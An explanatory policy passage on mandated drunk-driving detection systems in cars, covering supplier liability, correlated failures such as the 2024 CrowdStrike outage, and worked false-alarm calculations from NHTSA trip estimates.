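A carmaker may build a driver monitoring system from one company's camera, another's model and a third's chip. When the system misreads a face, each of the four companies can blame the others. The EU liability directive lets a victim sue the carmaker for a defective component, and a mandate elsewhere could do the same. Suppliers should have to share test results and known faults with the carmaker, and to keep old versions long enough for a court to examine them. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier should also have to announce each change in advance, because it could otherwise change the model without telling anyone.

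Mandates also make shared faults more dangerous by putting the same few models into most of a country's cars or hospitals. Suppose 10 million cars each have a 0.1% chance of failing to start on any day. If the failures are independent, about 10,000 cars fail every day, and repair services can cope. If one shared fault causes all the failures and strikes on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but about once every three years all 10 million cars fail on the same morning, including those that nurses and firefighters drive to work.

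Something similar happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers needed repair by hand. No law required organisations to use CrowdStrike's product specifically, but many had chosen it.

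A law can reduce this risk by requiring staged updates, like Tesla's in 2021, and a safe way to operate when the model fails. Using several suppliers also helps, but less so if they all train on the same public data.

### How many sober drivers would a 0.1% error rate stop?

The effect of false alarms depends on how often people use the system. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips and 127 million episodes of drunk driving a year in the United States. If each episode is one trip, people make about 622 million sober trips and 348,000 drunk ones a day.

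*Sober trips stopped per day = sober trips per day × false alarm rate*

Suppose every car has a detector that is right 99.9% of the time, for sober and drunk drivers alike.

| | Sober trips per day | Drunk trips per day |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 622 million | 348,000 |
| The car refuses to go | 622,000 | 347,650 |
| The car goes | 621 million | 350 |

The detector stops nearly every drunk driver, but 64% of the drivers it stops are sober. It makes about 227 million false stops a year, or roughly one for each licensed driver. NHTSA writes that 99.9% accuracy could cause "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, including missed drunk drivers, but it does not show its calculation. This lower estimate would fit the first years of a mandate, when only new cars have the system. If those cars make 5.5% of all trips, there are about 34,000 false stops a day.

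The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 16,000 sober trips for at least nine in ten stops to involve a drunk driver. Under the rule used for flight trials, showing this with 95% confidence would take 48,000 sober trips without a false alarm. The maker could afford this test for one version of the software, but would have to repeat much of it after a major update.

A second reading would correct some false stops, but not those with a lasting cause, such as a damaged sensor or a medical condition that affects the face. If errors were independent, a second reading would cut the false stops from 622,000 to about 620 a day. If one error in ten persists, about 63,000 sober drivers a day would still be stopped.

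Persistent errors also affect the same people repeatedly. If 1% of drivers account for half of the 227 million false stops, each of them gets stopped about 48 times a year. Who they are depends on the technology. A breath sensor with a typical error of 0.005 would wrongly stop a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.07, just below the legal limit of 0.08, about 2% of the time, but would almost never stop one who had drunk nothing. A camera system that monitors eye movements might stop people who are tired, ill or unlike the people in its training data.

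Even with these false stops, the mandate could do more good than harm. According to MADD, the insurer-funded institute IIHS estimates that it would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year. NHTSA's report puts the cost of each death at about $14.1 million in 2024 dollars, so the lives saved would be worth about $141 billion a year, or about $620 for each false stop. Most false stops would probably do much less harm than that, but some could do far more, such as one that keeps a driver from fleeing a wildfire. Public anger could also end the mandate long before it saved many lives, as happened in the 1970s with cars that would not start until people buckled up.

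How a car responds to signs of drunk driving matters as much as how accurately it detects them. Refusing to start is fairly safe in most places, but NHTSA warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. When the evidence of impairment is weaker, the car could limit its speed instead. An emergency override would also protect sober drivers from false alarms, but drunk drivers would use it too, so it might allow only one short trip and record each use.

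A drafter should therefore set a maximum rate of false stops across all drivers, a separate limit for people the system stops repeatedly, and a deadline for repairing or exempting their cars. Congress wrote only that the technology must work "accurately", and as of February 2026 NHTSA had not decided how accurate it must be.
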